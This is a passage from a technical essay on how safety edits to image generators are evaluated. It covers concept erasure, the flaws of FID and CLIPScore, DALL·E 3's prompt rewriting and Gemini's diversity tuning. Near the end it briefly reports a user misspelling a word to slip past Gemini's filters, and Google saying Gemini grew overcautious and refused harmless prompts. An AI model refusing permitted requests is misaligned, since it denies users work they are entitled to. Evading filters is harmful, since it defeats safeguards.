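If the preserved prompts point evenly in every direction, so that $\sum_j p_j p_j^\top = \lambda I$, the solution changes the output for any other word $x$ to

$$Wx = W_{\text{old}}\,x + \frac{c \cdot x}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,(v^* - W_{\text{old}}\,c)$$

Every word shifts in the same direction as the erased concept, in proportion to its similarity to that concept. With vectors of length 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the erased concept moves 91 percent of the distance from its original output to its harmless one. A word with a cosine of 0.6 to the concept moves by 55 percent of that full distance, and a word with a cosine of 0.1 moves by 9 percent.

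Moon and colleagues found similar damage with the other methods, which work differently. After Receler erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana in one of ten attempts (down from eight), a yellow bird in one (down from ten) and Mickey Mouse in none (down from nine). MACE drew some bananas, but in the wrong colour. The researchers picked these words by hand as illustrations, and ten images per word is a small sample. Still, the Receler model's FID was 13.27, almost the same as the original model's 13.20. Very few COCO captions mention bananas, so the loss has little effect on the score. ImageReward fell from 0.172 to 0.064, which is a clearer sign of a change but doesn't show what changed.

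### Prompts that name the erased concept

Moon and colleagues didn't use FID on the prompts that name the erased concept, because FID needs a reference set and there is no suitable one. For example, if Pikachu has been erased and the prompt asks for Pikachu holding an umbrella in the rain, a reference set containing pictures of Pikachu, whether official artwork or the original model's output, will give a failed erasure a better score than a successful one.

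Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* that the right reference images would come from a model retrained without the concept. Retraining takes far too much compute for routine evaluation, so Moon and colleagues instead used the aesthetic predictor, which scores each image on its own.

But the aesthetic score also depends on the subject of a picture, and erasure changes the subject. Receler almost completely removed both Édouard Manet's and Roy Lichtenstein's styles. The aesthetic score fell from 5.89 to 5.28 on the Manet prompts but stayed at about 5.12 on the Lichtenstein prompts. The simplest explanation is that the predictor scores Manet's paintings higher than Lichtenstein's comic-book panels, so removing Manet's style lowers the score more. Erasing SpongeBob with UCE raised the score from 4.96 to 5.26, presumably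 because the replacement looks more like the pictures that raters liked.

With the unsafe prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion raised the aesthetic score from 5.10 to 5.32, which fits the earlier finding that the predictor rarely gives nude paintings high scores. A fairer baseline for all these prompts would be the images the original model generates when the prompt names the substitute instead of the concept, such as "animated character" instead of "Pikachu". The subjects would then be similar, so any remaining gap in the score would be more likely to reflect quality.

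Moon and colleagues also checked the rest of the scene with a question-answering test similar to TIFA, which covered everything in the prompt except the erased concept. Here too, an edited model could score higher than the original. On the Pikachu prompts, MACE drew 73 percent of the other items and the original model drew 37 percent. The researchers suggest that the original model has trouble fitting everything in because it also has to draw Pikachu. If so, the gain is weak evidence that the edited model follows prompts better.

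### CLIPScore and the Eiffel Tower

CLIPScore has the opposite problem on these prompts, because it should fall when erasure works. Fuchi and Takagi erased "Eiffel Tower" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three existing methods and their own, which slightly alters the text encoder using four photographs. They measured raw CLIPScores for the tower and two other landmarks.

| Method | Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
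|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| ESD | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 |
| Fuchi and Takagi | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |

CLIPScore compares each image with a prompt that still contains the words "Eiffel Tower". If the edited model draws something else, the score falls by an amount that depends on what it draws. Fuchi and Takagi's method usually produced a different tower, which still partly fits the prompt, while ESD produced pictures unrelated to the prompt.

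Papers that treat a lower score on the erased concept as better would therefore rank ESD first. But Fuchi and Takagi saw no Eiffel Tower in any method's pictures and didn't think ESD's were the best. Pure noise would also score low, so this column doesn't distinguish a clean erasure from a broken model. A high score could also mean either a sensible replacement or a failed erasure.

The other two columns are easier to interpret because the model should still be able to draw those landmarks. ESD lost 37 percent of its score on Tokyo Tower, Fuchi and Takagi's method lost 7 percent, and SPM lost 2 percent. On the triumphal arch, which looks much less like the Eiffel Tower, no method lost more than about 4 percent. Averaging all three columns would mix the intended effect of the edit with the damage to other landmarks.

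### Photographs or the original model's images

On COCO captions, FID can reasonably be measured against COCO's photographs or against the original model's own images, among other reference sets. In the clutter example, the photographs have mean 10 and the original model has mean 8, with the same spread. Suppose one edit moves the model's mean to 9 and another moves it to 7, leaving the spread unchanged. Both edited models have an FID of 1 against the original model's images. Against the photographs, the first edit improves FID from 4 to 1, and the second worsens it to 9.

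The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how far the two versions can diverge:

$$\left|\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{original, photos}}} - \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{edited, original}}}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{edited, photos}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{original, photos}}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{edited, original}}}$$

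These limits are very loose. In Moon and colleagues' study, the original model's FID against photographs was 13.2. If an edited model's FID against the original model is 4, its FID against photographs could be anywhere from 2.7 to 31.7.

Moon and colleagues report both versions, averaged over the 31 versions of the model for each method.

| Method | FID against photographs | FID against the original model's images |
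|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | 0 |
| MACE | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| Ablating Concepts | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| UCE | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| ESD | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.5 | 21.6 |

MACE ranks first on FID when the reference images are photographs, but fifth when they are the original model's images. Of its 30 models for celebrities, styles and characters, 29 had a lower FID against photographs than the unedited model did. Erasing a celebrity is unlikely to have improved images of unrelated scenes. More likely, the edit happened to shift the COCO images slightly towards the photographs, much as in the clutter example. ImageReward on the same captions fell from 0.172 to about zero.

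How the scores are averaged also matters. In the first table, MACE had only the fifth-best FID because its model with unsafe content erased (FID 22.2) made up a quarter of the average. Here, that model is one of 31 in the average.

FID against the original model's images measures only how much the images differ, so it counts an improvement as damage. Fuchi and Takagi also object to treating the original model as correct, since its pictures of Tokyo Tower had the wrong shape before any editing. Neither version of FID detects damage to related concepts well. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion are tied at 4.5 in the second column, but Safe Latent Diffusion drew nearly twice as many related words.

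*TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a two-stage erasure method, reports FID only against the original model's images. After erasing sexual content, its method scored 12.1, compared with 10.5 for SPM, 13.6 for UCE and 17.4 for MACE. The table has no FID for the original model, since that would compare the model with itself. The 12.1 can't be compared with the unedited model's 13.2 in Moon and colleagues' study, which was measured against photographs. Chen and colleagues also used only 3,000 images, so the sampling penalty probably inflates all their figures.

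The TRCE paper's protocol does detect severe damage. Erasing seven categories of harmful content at once with MACE raised FID to 56.3 and lowered CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) to 21.7, from 31.0 for the original model. With TRCE, FID was 12.1 and CLIPScore was 30.5.

### A higher FID after training on synthetic images

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reinforcement learning. The model makes several images for each prompt, the preference model HPSv2 scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a prompt is unsafe, the method first shifts its text vector towards descriptions of safe pictures, so that a safe image earns the higher reward. The paper compares the resulting model with other methods against a COCO reference set, using 3,000 captions.

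| Model | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.313 | 37.35 |
| UCE | 0.311 | 37.41 |
| SPM | 0.312 | 38.05 |
| FMN | 0.311 | 38.10 |
| ESD | 0.303 | 40.73 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 0.311 | 52.28 |
| SalUn | 0.282 | 70.96 |
| Scissorhands | 0.223 | 172.88 |
| EraseDiff | 0.179 | 307.70 |

FID and CLIP similarity both clearly show that EraseDiff and Scissorhands badly damaged the model. Kumar and colleagues also found that these two methods often produced distorted images. FID is useful for detecting damage this large because the choice of reference set hardly affects the result.

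The 40 percent rise in FID for SafeDiffusion-R1 is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues attribute it mainly to training on the model's own synthetic images, which differ from COCO's photographs, and they treat FID as a sign that the output has shifted rather than a direct measure of quality. The model's GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 47.8 percent, which would be surprising if its pictures had become generally worse.

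Alam and colleagues found a result consistent with this explanation. They fine-tuned eleven safety-edited models on COCO images and captions, and FID fell for all of them, by 0.8 points for MACE, the least, and 217 for EraseDiff, the most. Training on pictures similar to the reference set seems to lower FID, so training on different pictures could well raise it. However, the fine-tuning probably also repaired some real damage, particularly in EraseDiff.

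There are other possible explanations for SafeDiffusion-R1's FID. Rewarding high HPSv2 scores could push images towards the polished look that preference models favour and that FID against COCO penalises, as it probably did with SDXL. The training could also have made the images more alike. Kumar and colleagues report no separate measure of variety, and the GenEval gain doesn't rule this out because GenEval doesn't measure variety either. The training set also included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's, though a version trained only on nudity prompts kept some of the gain, reaching 44.1 percent. Generating 20 images per prompt with each model and comparing their variety would test whether the training made the images more alike.

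Absolute FIDs from different experiments are not comparable, even within this paper. In a separate test of reward designs, the same original model had an FID of 90.91, and the model trained with the steering reward had 98.52, only 8 percent higher. In that test, a version trained only to avoid unsafe prompts reached 167.49, and its images were blurred and had lost their structure.

### Combining the scores into one number

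Alam and colleagues' benchmark, SPQR, reduces safety ($S$), prompt adherence ($P$), quality ($Q$) and robustness to later fine-tuning ($R$) to a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{Q} + \dfrac{1}{R}}$$

SPQR calculates its prompt adherence score ($P$) from CLIPScore and its quality score ($Q$) from FID. The overall score is the harmonic mean of safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, so it stays low if any one of them is low. EraseDiff scored 0.988 for safety, 0.593 for prompt adherence and 0.726 for robustness, but only 0.050 for quality. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.59, while the SPQR score is 0.166.

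That 0.050 is not a property of EraseDiff's images alone, because the quality formula is the best-to-worst scaling described earlier:

$$Q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{worst}} - \mathrm{FID}}{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{worst}} - \mathrm{FID}_{\text{best}}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the worst method from scoring exactly zero, which would make its harmonic mean zero too. The paper suggests 0.001, but its scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 run from 0.050 to 0.950, which implies a value of 0.05. With 0.001, EraseDiff's SPQR score would be 0.004 instead of 0.166, so the constant largely determines the score of whichever method comes last.

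Leaving out a single competitor can change a method's scores considerably. In the published figures, Scissorhands has the second-worst quality score, 0.411, and an SPQR score of 0.575. If Alam and colleagues had left out EraseDiff, Scissorhands would have had the worst quality score, 0.050, and its SPQR score would have dropped to 0.163. SalUn's quality score would have fallen from 0.724 to about 0.57 and its SPQR score from 0.809 to about 0.75.

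A more serious drawback for measuring quality cost is that the formula does not compare the methods with the unmodified model. Adding 20 points to every method's FID would leave every quality score unchanged. The best of the eleven methods gets 0.950 whether it preserved the original model's quality or only damaged it less than the others did.

Alam and colleagues tested whether the scaling affected their conclusions by replacing the best and worst FIDs with fixed limits of 0 and 400. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.991 with the old one. The top three methods (RECE, UCE and ESD) stayed the same, and only EraseDiff and FMN, at the bottom, changed places. So the order of the methods is fairly stable, although their scores are not. Fixed limits make a method's score independent of its competitors, but the range is so wide that a 10-point rise in FID lowers the quality score by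 only 0.025. In the COCO comparison above, SafeDiffusion-R1's 15-point rise would lower its quality score by less than 0.04.

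## Automatic prompt revision in DALL·E 3

In the erasure studies, the image model received each prompt exactly as the evaluator wrote it. In DALL·E 3, which OpenAI launched in October 2023, the language model GPT-4 rewrote prompts before the image model received them. A user could therefore get a sharp, attractive picture that closely followed the rewritten prompt rather than their own.

### Added detail and safety changes

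GPT-4 rewrote prompts partly to add detail, because DALL·E 3 works best with long descriptions. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, attribute this to its training captions, of which 95 percent were long, descriptive and machine-written and 5 percent were original. For their tests, they instructed GPT-4 to turn short prompts into extremely detailed ones of 15 to 80 words. Nothing in these instructions concerns safety. In one of their examples, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, whose sword glows blue.

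GPT-4 also changed prompts to make them comply with OpenAI's policies. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically, and added specific attributes to descriptions of people. The table gives examples from the system card, OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the same feature in Microsoft's cloud service.

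| User's prompt | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline | Adds a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier | Detail |
| A grid of tessellated cubes | Adds an isometric perspective, even lighting and a digital style | Detail |
| LeBron James as a jockey | LeBron James becomes "a professional basketball player" | Safety |
| Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele in Hawaii | Kim Jong-un becomes "a political leader" | Safety |

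The added detail can change a picture as much as the safety edits do. If the rewrite adds a sunset, someone who wanted a plain grey skyline would have to ask again, and the next rewrite might add one too. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning and may not suit individual users.

Developers using DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API could not turn off prompt rewriting. *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's explanation that it rewrites prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail", and gives its suggested workaround of beginning the prompt with a request to use it unchanged. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a user found an image beautiful but "too much" and asked the system not to revise the prompt, without success. The API did return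 the rewritten prompt with the image.

Safety rewriting can also replace a refusal. OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 prompts from its trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them, the image component refused another 29.0 percent, and 0.7 percent produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5 percent produced an image without one, presumably in many cases because GPT-4 had removed the name. OpenAI intended these images to differ from the request, but the same rule could also replace a specific brand of soft drink in a harmless still life with an unbranded can.

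### Copying a target image

To measure what is lost when a prompt is rewritten, an evaluator needs to know what the user wanted. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) knew this because they chose the target images themselves. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and analysed results from the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each participant saw one of 15 images, such as a woman with a shopping basket or an abstract painting, and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it. The researchers paid a bonus to the best-performing fifth.

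The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual silent prompt revision, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. They generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the cosine similarity between each image's CLIP vector and that of the target, the picture the participant was trying to make. CLIPScore instead compares an image with a text. The results held with DreamSim, a measure designed to match people's sense of visual similarity.

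Participants using DALL·E 3 without deliberate revision scored 0.0164 higher on average than those using DALL·E 2. With revision, the gain was only 0.0069. The share of the benefit that revision erased is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 0.58$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 76 percent. This is a share of a modest gain. The 0.0164 amounts to about 0.19 standard deviations of participants' performance, so revision cost about 0.11 standard deviations.

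In a second analysis, the team resubmitted prompts written for DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3, and similarity rose by 0.0084 with no change in wording. The other 0.0079 of the gain came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. Their prompts for DALL·E 3 were 24 percent longer, but the study didn't test whether the extra length or some other change in wording produced this gain. Revision lowered similarity by 0.0095, slightly more than the 0.0079 gained from adaptation.

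The loss from revision may be larger than measured, because the hidden instruction often failed. GPT-4 still changed 59 percent of the prompts in the supposedly unrevised group. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the similarity between original and final prompts averaged 77 in that group and 44 in the revised group. The experiment therefore compares light revision with heavy revision.

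The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety changes. Jahani and colleagues inspected the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly altered the meaning. A safety policy would change little in a prompt for a shopping basket or an abstract painting, so added detail probably caused most of the loss. The team also dropped some prompts that had triggered a safety filter, which removes refusals from the comparison. Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same prompts through four versions of the rewriter: one that only adds detail, one that only makes safety changes, one that does both and one that does neither.

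Copying a picture is also an unusually strict task. A user with only a vague idea of a skyline might welcome the sunset. Jahani and colleagues note that revision may help in other settings.

Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the same system. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 12 May 2026 as its removal date from the company's own interface. The method would still work on OpenAI's 2026 image systems, which can also develop a prompt before generating the image.

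### One image, two prompts

Most evaluators have no target image, so they must score the picture against a text. Suppose the user asks for "a medic bandaging a boxer's bleeding eyebrow, two spectators behind the ropes", and the rewriter changes this to "a medic in a white coat bandages a boxer's bruised eyebrow under warm arena lights, with a cheering crowd behind the ropes". Suppose also that the image model draws the second prompt perfectly.

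A question-answering test built from the rewritten prompt might check for a medic, white coat, boxer, bandaging, bruised eyebrow, warm lights, cheering crowd and ropes. The image gets 8 out of 8. A test built from the user's prompt might check for a medic, boxer, bandaging, bleeding eyebrow, two spectators and ropes. The same image gets 4 out of 6, because it shows no blood and far more than two spectators.

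CLIPScore can even report an improvement. Let $c$ be the user's prompt, $c'$ the rewritten one, $v$ the image the model would have made from $c$, and $v'$ the image it made from $c'$. Write $s$ for the raw cosine. An evaluator who scores each image against the prompt that produced it will report $s(c',v') - s(c,v)$, which splits into two parts:

$$s(c',v') - s(c,v) = \underbrace{\big[s(c,v') - s(c,v)\big]}_{\text{change in fit to the user's prompt}} + \underbrace{\big[s(c',v') - s(c,v')\big]}_{\text{effect of swapping the text}}$$

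With invented values of 0.312 for $s(c,v)$, 0.300 for $s(c,v')$ and 0.335 for $s(c',v')$, the score against the user's prompt falls by 0.012. Replacing that prompt with the revised one adds 0.035, so the evaluator reports a gain of 0.023. The 0.035 comes from scoring the same image against two texts, so it doesn't show whether the user's image got better.

The text effect can be large. Betker and colleagues found that the same models scored roughly 26 to 27 with short original captions and 31 to 33 with long descriptive ones. Rewritten prompts may not raise scores as much, because the program that wrote the descriptive captions took CLIP's image vector as its input and may have tended to produce descriptions that CLIP matches easily. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, or pieces of words, so it would cut off the end of the 86-word Seattle rewrite.

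If a rewriter turned every request into "a golden retriever on a beach", CLIPScore against the rewritten prompts would be excellent. FID would probably detect the problem, because a set of only dog images differs greatly from COCO, but it would be much less likely to detect a rewriter that replaces two spectators with a crowd.

### Which prompt researchers use

In OpenAI's automatic test of DALL·E 3, Betker and colleagues made images from the original DrawBench prompts and from GPT-4's longer versions. A vision model judged all the images against the original prompts. With the longer prompts, the share judged correct rose from 70.4 to 81.0 percent for DALL·E 3, from 49.0 to 52.4 percent for DALL·E 2, and from 46.9 to 51.1 percent for SDXL.

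This is fair evidence that rewriting can help an image match the user's original prompt. One DrawBench prompt describes someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. GPT-4 rewrote it to describe a customer holding a gigantic coin and a cashier handing over a tiny pizza, so the image model had much less to infer.

But the test did not penalize unwanted additions. The researchers told the vision model not to nitpick and to ignore objects that the caption doesn't mention. A picture with an unrequested sunset and mountain would still pass. Question-answering tests such as TIFA have the same gap, since their questions come only from the prompt. Scoring against the user's prompt therefore catches what a rewriter removed or contradicted but may miss what it added. Extraneous detail was one of the main faults that Jahani and colleagues found.

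In the human test of prompt following, Betker and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's rewritten caption. DALL·E 3 won with an Elo rating of 153, against −105 for Midjourney 5.2 and −190 for SDXL. These ratings measure how well each model followed GPT-4's caption, not whether GPT-4 kept to the user's request. In the tests of style and coherence, raters saw no caption.

In more recent work, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its images would be more varied. They measured CLIP similarity, HPSv2 and PickScore against the original prompts, not the rewritten ones. Their method, DARS, adapts GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by reducing the reward for images that resemble others in the same batch. The table shows results on COCO captions with one of their two language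 models. The last column is the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct images in a group.

| Rewriter | Reward in training | CLIP similarity | HPSv2 | PickScore | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 | 0.26 | 21.53 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | Aesthetic gain and CLIP | 0.24 | 0.23 | 20.92 | 8.8 |
| DARS | Aesthetic gain and CLIP | 0.24 | 0.23 | 20.80 | 13.0 |
| GRPO | CLIP above 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 21.24 | 9.5 |
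| DARS | CLIP above 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 20.34 | 20.1 |

No rewriter in the study beat the unrewritten prompts on any of the three scores. Under the preference formula, the 0.73 PickScore gap between no rewriting and the first DARS model implies that people would choose the unrewritten image about two thirds of the time. Rewriting made the images considerably more varied, which FID computed on one image per caption might not detect.

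These results don't support the idea that longer, more detailed prompts raise preference scores measured against the original prompt, although OpenAI told developers that more detailed prompts generally produce better images. The results don't separate the effect of length from the other changes the rewriters learned. They also don't show whether such prompts raise aesthetic scores, because Shekhawat and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor in training but not in their evaluation.

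Their training reward does show how a higher aesthetic score can offset drift from the prompt. It multiplies CLIP similarity by $e^{\Delta a}$, where $\Delta a$ is the rise in aesthetic score over an image made from the original prompt. If similarity falls from 0.27 to 0.24, an aesthetic gain of only 0.12 on a ten-point scale offsets the loss. The other reward does not distinguish between similarities above 0.2, and the similarity for DARS fell to 0.22. A paper that scored such a rewriter with the aesthetic predictor alone could report a gain while the images moved away from what users asked for.

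### Rewriting only unsafe prompts

Some researchers rewrite prompts only for safety, which removes the confusion with added detail. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, designed a rewriter that tries to make the smallest edit that brings a prompt within a safety limit. A language model proposes several versions $c'$ of the user's prompt $c$, and the program picks the one with the lowest value of

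$$J(c') = d(c, c') + \alpha \max\big(\hat u(c') - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

The distance $d$ is the angle between the two prompts' vectors, $\hat u$ is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the risk, $\tau$ is the tolerated risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The user's own prompt is one of the candidates.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 10. If the model rates the boxer prompt at 0.6, leaving it unchanged gives an objective of 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5. Changing "bleeding" to "bruised" might give a distance of 0.3 and a risk of 0.08, for an objective of 0.3. "A medic greets a boxer" has an even lower risk but a larger distance, say 0.8, so the program chooses "bruised". If the model had rated the original at 0.08, its objective would have been zero and the prompt would have gone through unchanged.

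The image model then generates a picture from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model checks the picture. If the picture's risk is above the same tolerance, the process starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with two earlier safety rewriters, POSI and VALOR, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They counted the inappropriate images generated from the unsafe prompts in the CoProV2 benchmark and computed FID and CLIPScore on 3,000 COCO captions.

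| Method | Inappropriate images | FID | CLIPScore (×100) | COCO captions left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 51% | 32.34 | 33.42 | – |
| POSI | 16% | 34.26 | 28.49 | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 32.61 | 33.28 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 4% | 32.46 | 33.36 | 97.7% |

POSI rewrote about three quarters of these harmless captions. CLIPScore fell by 15 percent and FID rose by only 6 percent, so the decline was much clearer in CLIPScore. The larger change in CLIPScore makes sense if Lee and colleagues scored the images against the original COCO captions, as their description of the metric suggests. CLIPScore might have fallen little or not at all if they had scored the same images against POSI's rewrites. These figures come from a competing team, which may not have run POSI as its developers would.

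The new method's scores are almost identical to those of the unprotected model, but mostly because it rarely acts on COCO. About 98 percent of the captions went through unchanged, so most of the images were bound to be similar. If the whole drop of 0.06 in CLIPScore came from the other 2.3 percent, those captions lost about 2.6 points each. The equivalent figure for POSI is about 6.7 points. Both estimates are rough, because rounding matters for such a small drop and the image check can also replace pictures made from unchanged prompts. Still, a loss of 2.6 points on a rewritten prompt is considerable, and it is not visible in the average of 33.36.

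Harmless prompts close to the policy's limits would be a better test, since the method would presumably rewrite more of them. CoProV2 pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe one. Lee and colleagues could start with the safe prompts from its 8,000 test pairs and report how many the program rewrites and how well the resulting images fit the original prompts. They acknowledge that when unsafe content is central to a request, the rewriter may have to give up the request's meaning to meet the limit.

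### How much a safety measure has to change

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much any safety intervention must change a model's output. Fix one prompt. Let $P$ be the original model's probability distribution over images for that prompt, and $Q$ the distribution after the intervention. For a rewriter, $Q$ is what the unchanged model produces from the rewritten prompt. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of images:

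$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. Now let $A$ be the set of unsafe images, and suppose the intervention lowers its probability by $d$. The distance is the largest difference over all sets, so it can't be smaller than the difference for this one:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \;\ge\; P(\text{unsafe}) - Q(\text{unsafe}) = d$$

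If a prompt used to give unsafe images 40 percent of the time and now gives them 5 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.35.

The same holds when a classifier gives each image a risk $U$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The average risk can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] = \int_0^1 P(U \ge t)\, dt$$

because an image with a risk of 0.7 counts at every threshold $t$ up to 0.7 and so contributes 0.7. At each threshold, $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most the total variation distance, so their average risks can't differ by more than that either.

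Lee and colleagues show that, averaged over prompts, the distance from the original model must be at least as large as the fall in risk. They call this a safety–prompt alignment trade-off and suggest that it helps explain why changes to a model so often damage its output on harmless prompts.

The bound does not imply any such damage. If a prompt never produced unsafe images, $d$ is zero, and the bound only requires the distance to be at least zero, which is always true. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts give unsafe images half the time and the other 90 never do. Removing every unsafe image lowers the average risk by 0.05, so the average distance must be at least 0.05. A distance of 0.5 on each of the 10 risky prompts produces that average, so the other 90 can stay unchanged.

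A program can reach this minimum by drawing images from the original model until one is safe and showing only that one. If half of a prompt's images are unsafe, each safe image becomes twice as likely and the unsafe ones never appear, so the distance is exactly 0.5. Prompts that never produce unsafe images are unaffected. In practice the classifier wrongly rejects some harmless images, but that loss comes from the classifier's mistakes, not from the bound.

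Some benign prompts produce unsafe images, such as the beach scenes that Stable Diffusion sometimes sexualises. The model's output on these prompts has to change, but total variation, like FID against the original model's images, measures only how much it changes. Replacing an unwanted sexualised picture with an ordinary one adds as much distance as replacing a good picture with a smeared one.

The way the interventions work explains damage to harmless prompts more directly. UCE's edit shifts every word in proportion to its similarity to the erased one, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers without checking whether the prompt is risky. Lee and colleagues found that, among the methods they tested, those that suppressed more unsafe images also tended to move further from the original model on COCO captions, as measured by FID. But their own rewriter had the lowest rate of inappropriate images and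 left nearly all the captions unchanged, which is good evidence that the pattern is avoidable.

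## Prompt rewriting for demographic diversity

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), users had complained that Gemini produced Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples when asked for straight ones. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes a user who asked for a German soldier in 1943, misspelling "soldier" on purpose to get past the filters. Gemini apparently responded with Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms.

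Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. Over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and said that users who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for. He did not say whether the tuning altered users' prompts, the model or both.

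Developers take such measures because, without them, image generators tend to show a narrow range of people. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) made 16 images of an underwriter with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a classifier labelled 11 of them White. If a user asks for a medic bandaging a boxer, a rewriter like DALL·E 3's can make the medic an Indian woman without contradicting the request, but if it does the same to a pope, the picture is wrong.

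### DivBench

In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built DivBench, a benchmark that measures both too little diversity and diversity that contradicts the prompt. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open (such as "farmer", "CEO" and "pirate"), 20 fix the gender (such as "pope" and "firewoman"), and 20 fix the race (such as "samurai" and "Viking"). They checked the fixed attributes against Wikipedia and Wikidata. For example, Wikidata lists only men as kings of France, so that title would count as male.

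The researchers generated 100 images per prompt, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, labelled the gender and race of the people in them. The scores compare the labels that appear with the labels that should:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels shown}}{\text{all labels shown}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels shown}}{\text{labels that should appear}}$$

Precision falls when a model adds diversity that the prompt rules out, and recall falls when it leaves out people who should appear. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Looking only at gender:

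| Prompt | Should appear | Model shows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Men | Men and women | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEO | Men and women | Men | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

F1 therefore gives equal weight to showing a female pope and failing to show female CEOs. The definitions also set no minimum number of images for a group to count as shown. If one image is enough, a single woman among 100 popes halves precision, and one among 100 CEOs gives perfect recall.

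Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators. Nearly all had high precision, but most had poor recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall and F1 but was more likely to add diversity where it didn't belong. DALL·E 3 came second on F1, mainly because of its precision. Its weak recall is a little surprising, since OpenAI designed its prompt rewriter to diversify the people in images.

The team then tried three ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5's images more diverse. The crudest, a version of the steering method FairDiffusion, pushed images towards a randomly chosen gender and race whatever the prompt said, which lowered precision. The other two first had the language model Llama 3 repeatedly complete a sentence about the gender and descent of, say, a pope's face, and a majority vote decided which attributes could vary. One then steered the image only towards those attributes, and the other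 wrote them into the prompt.

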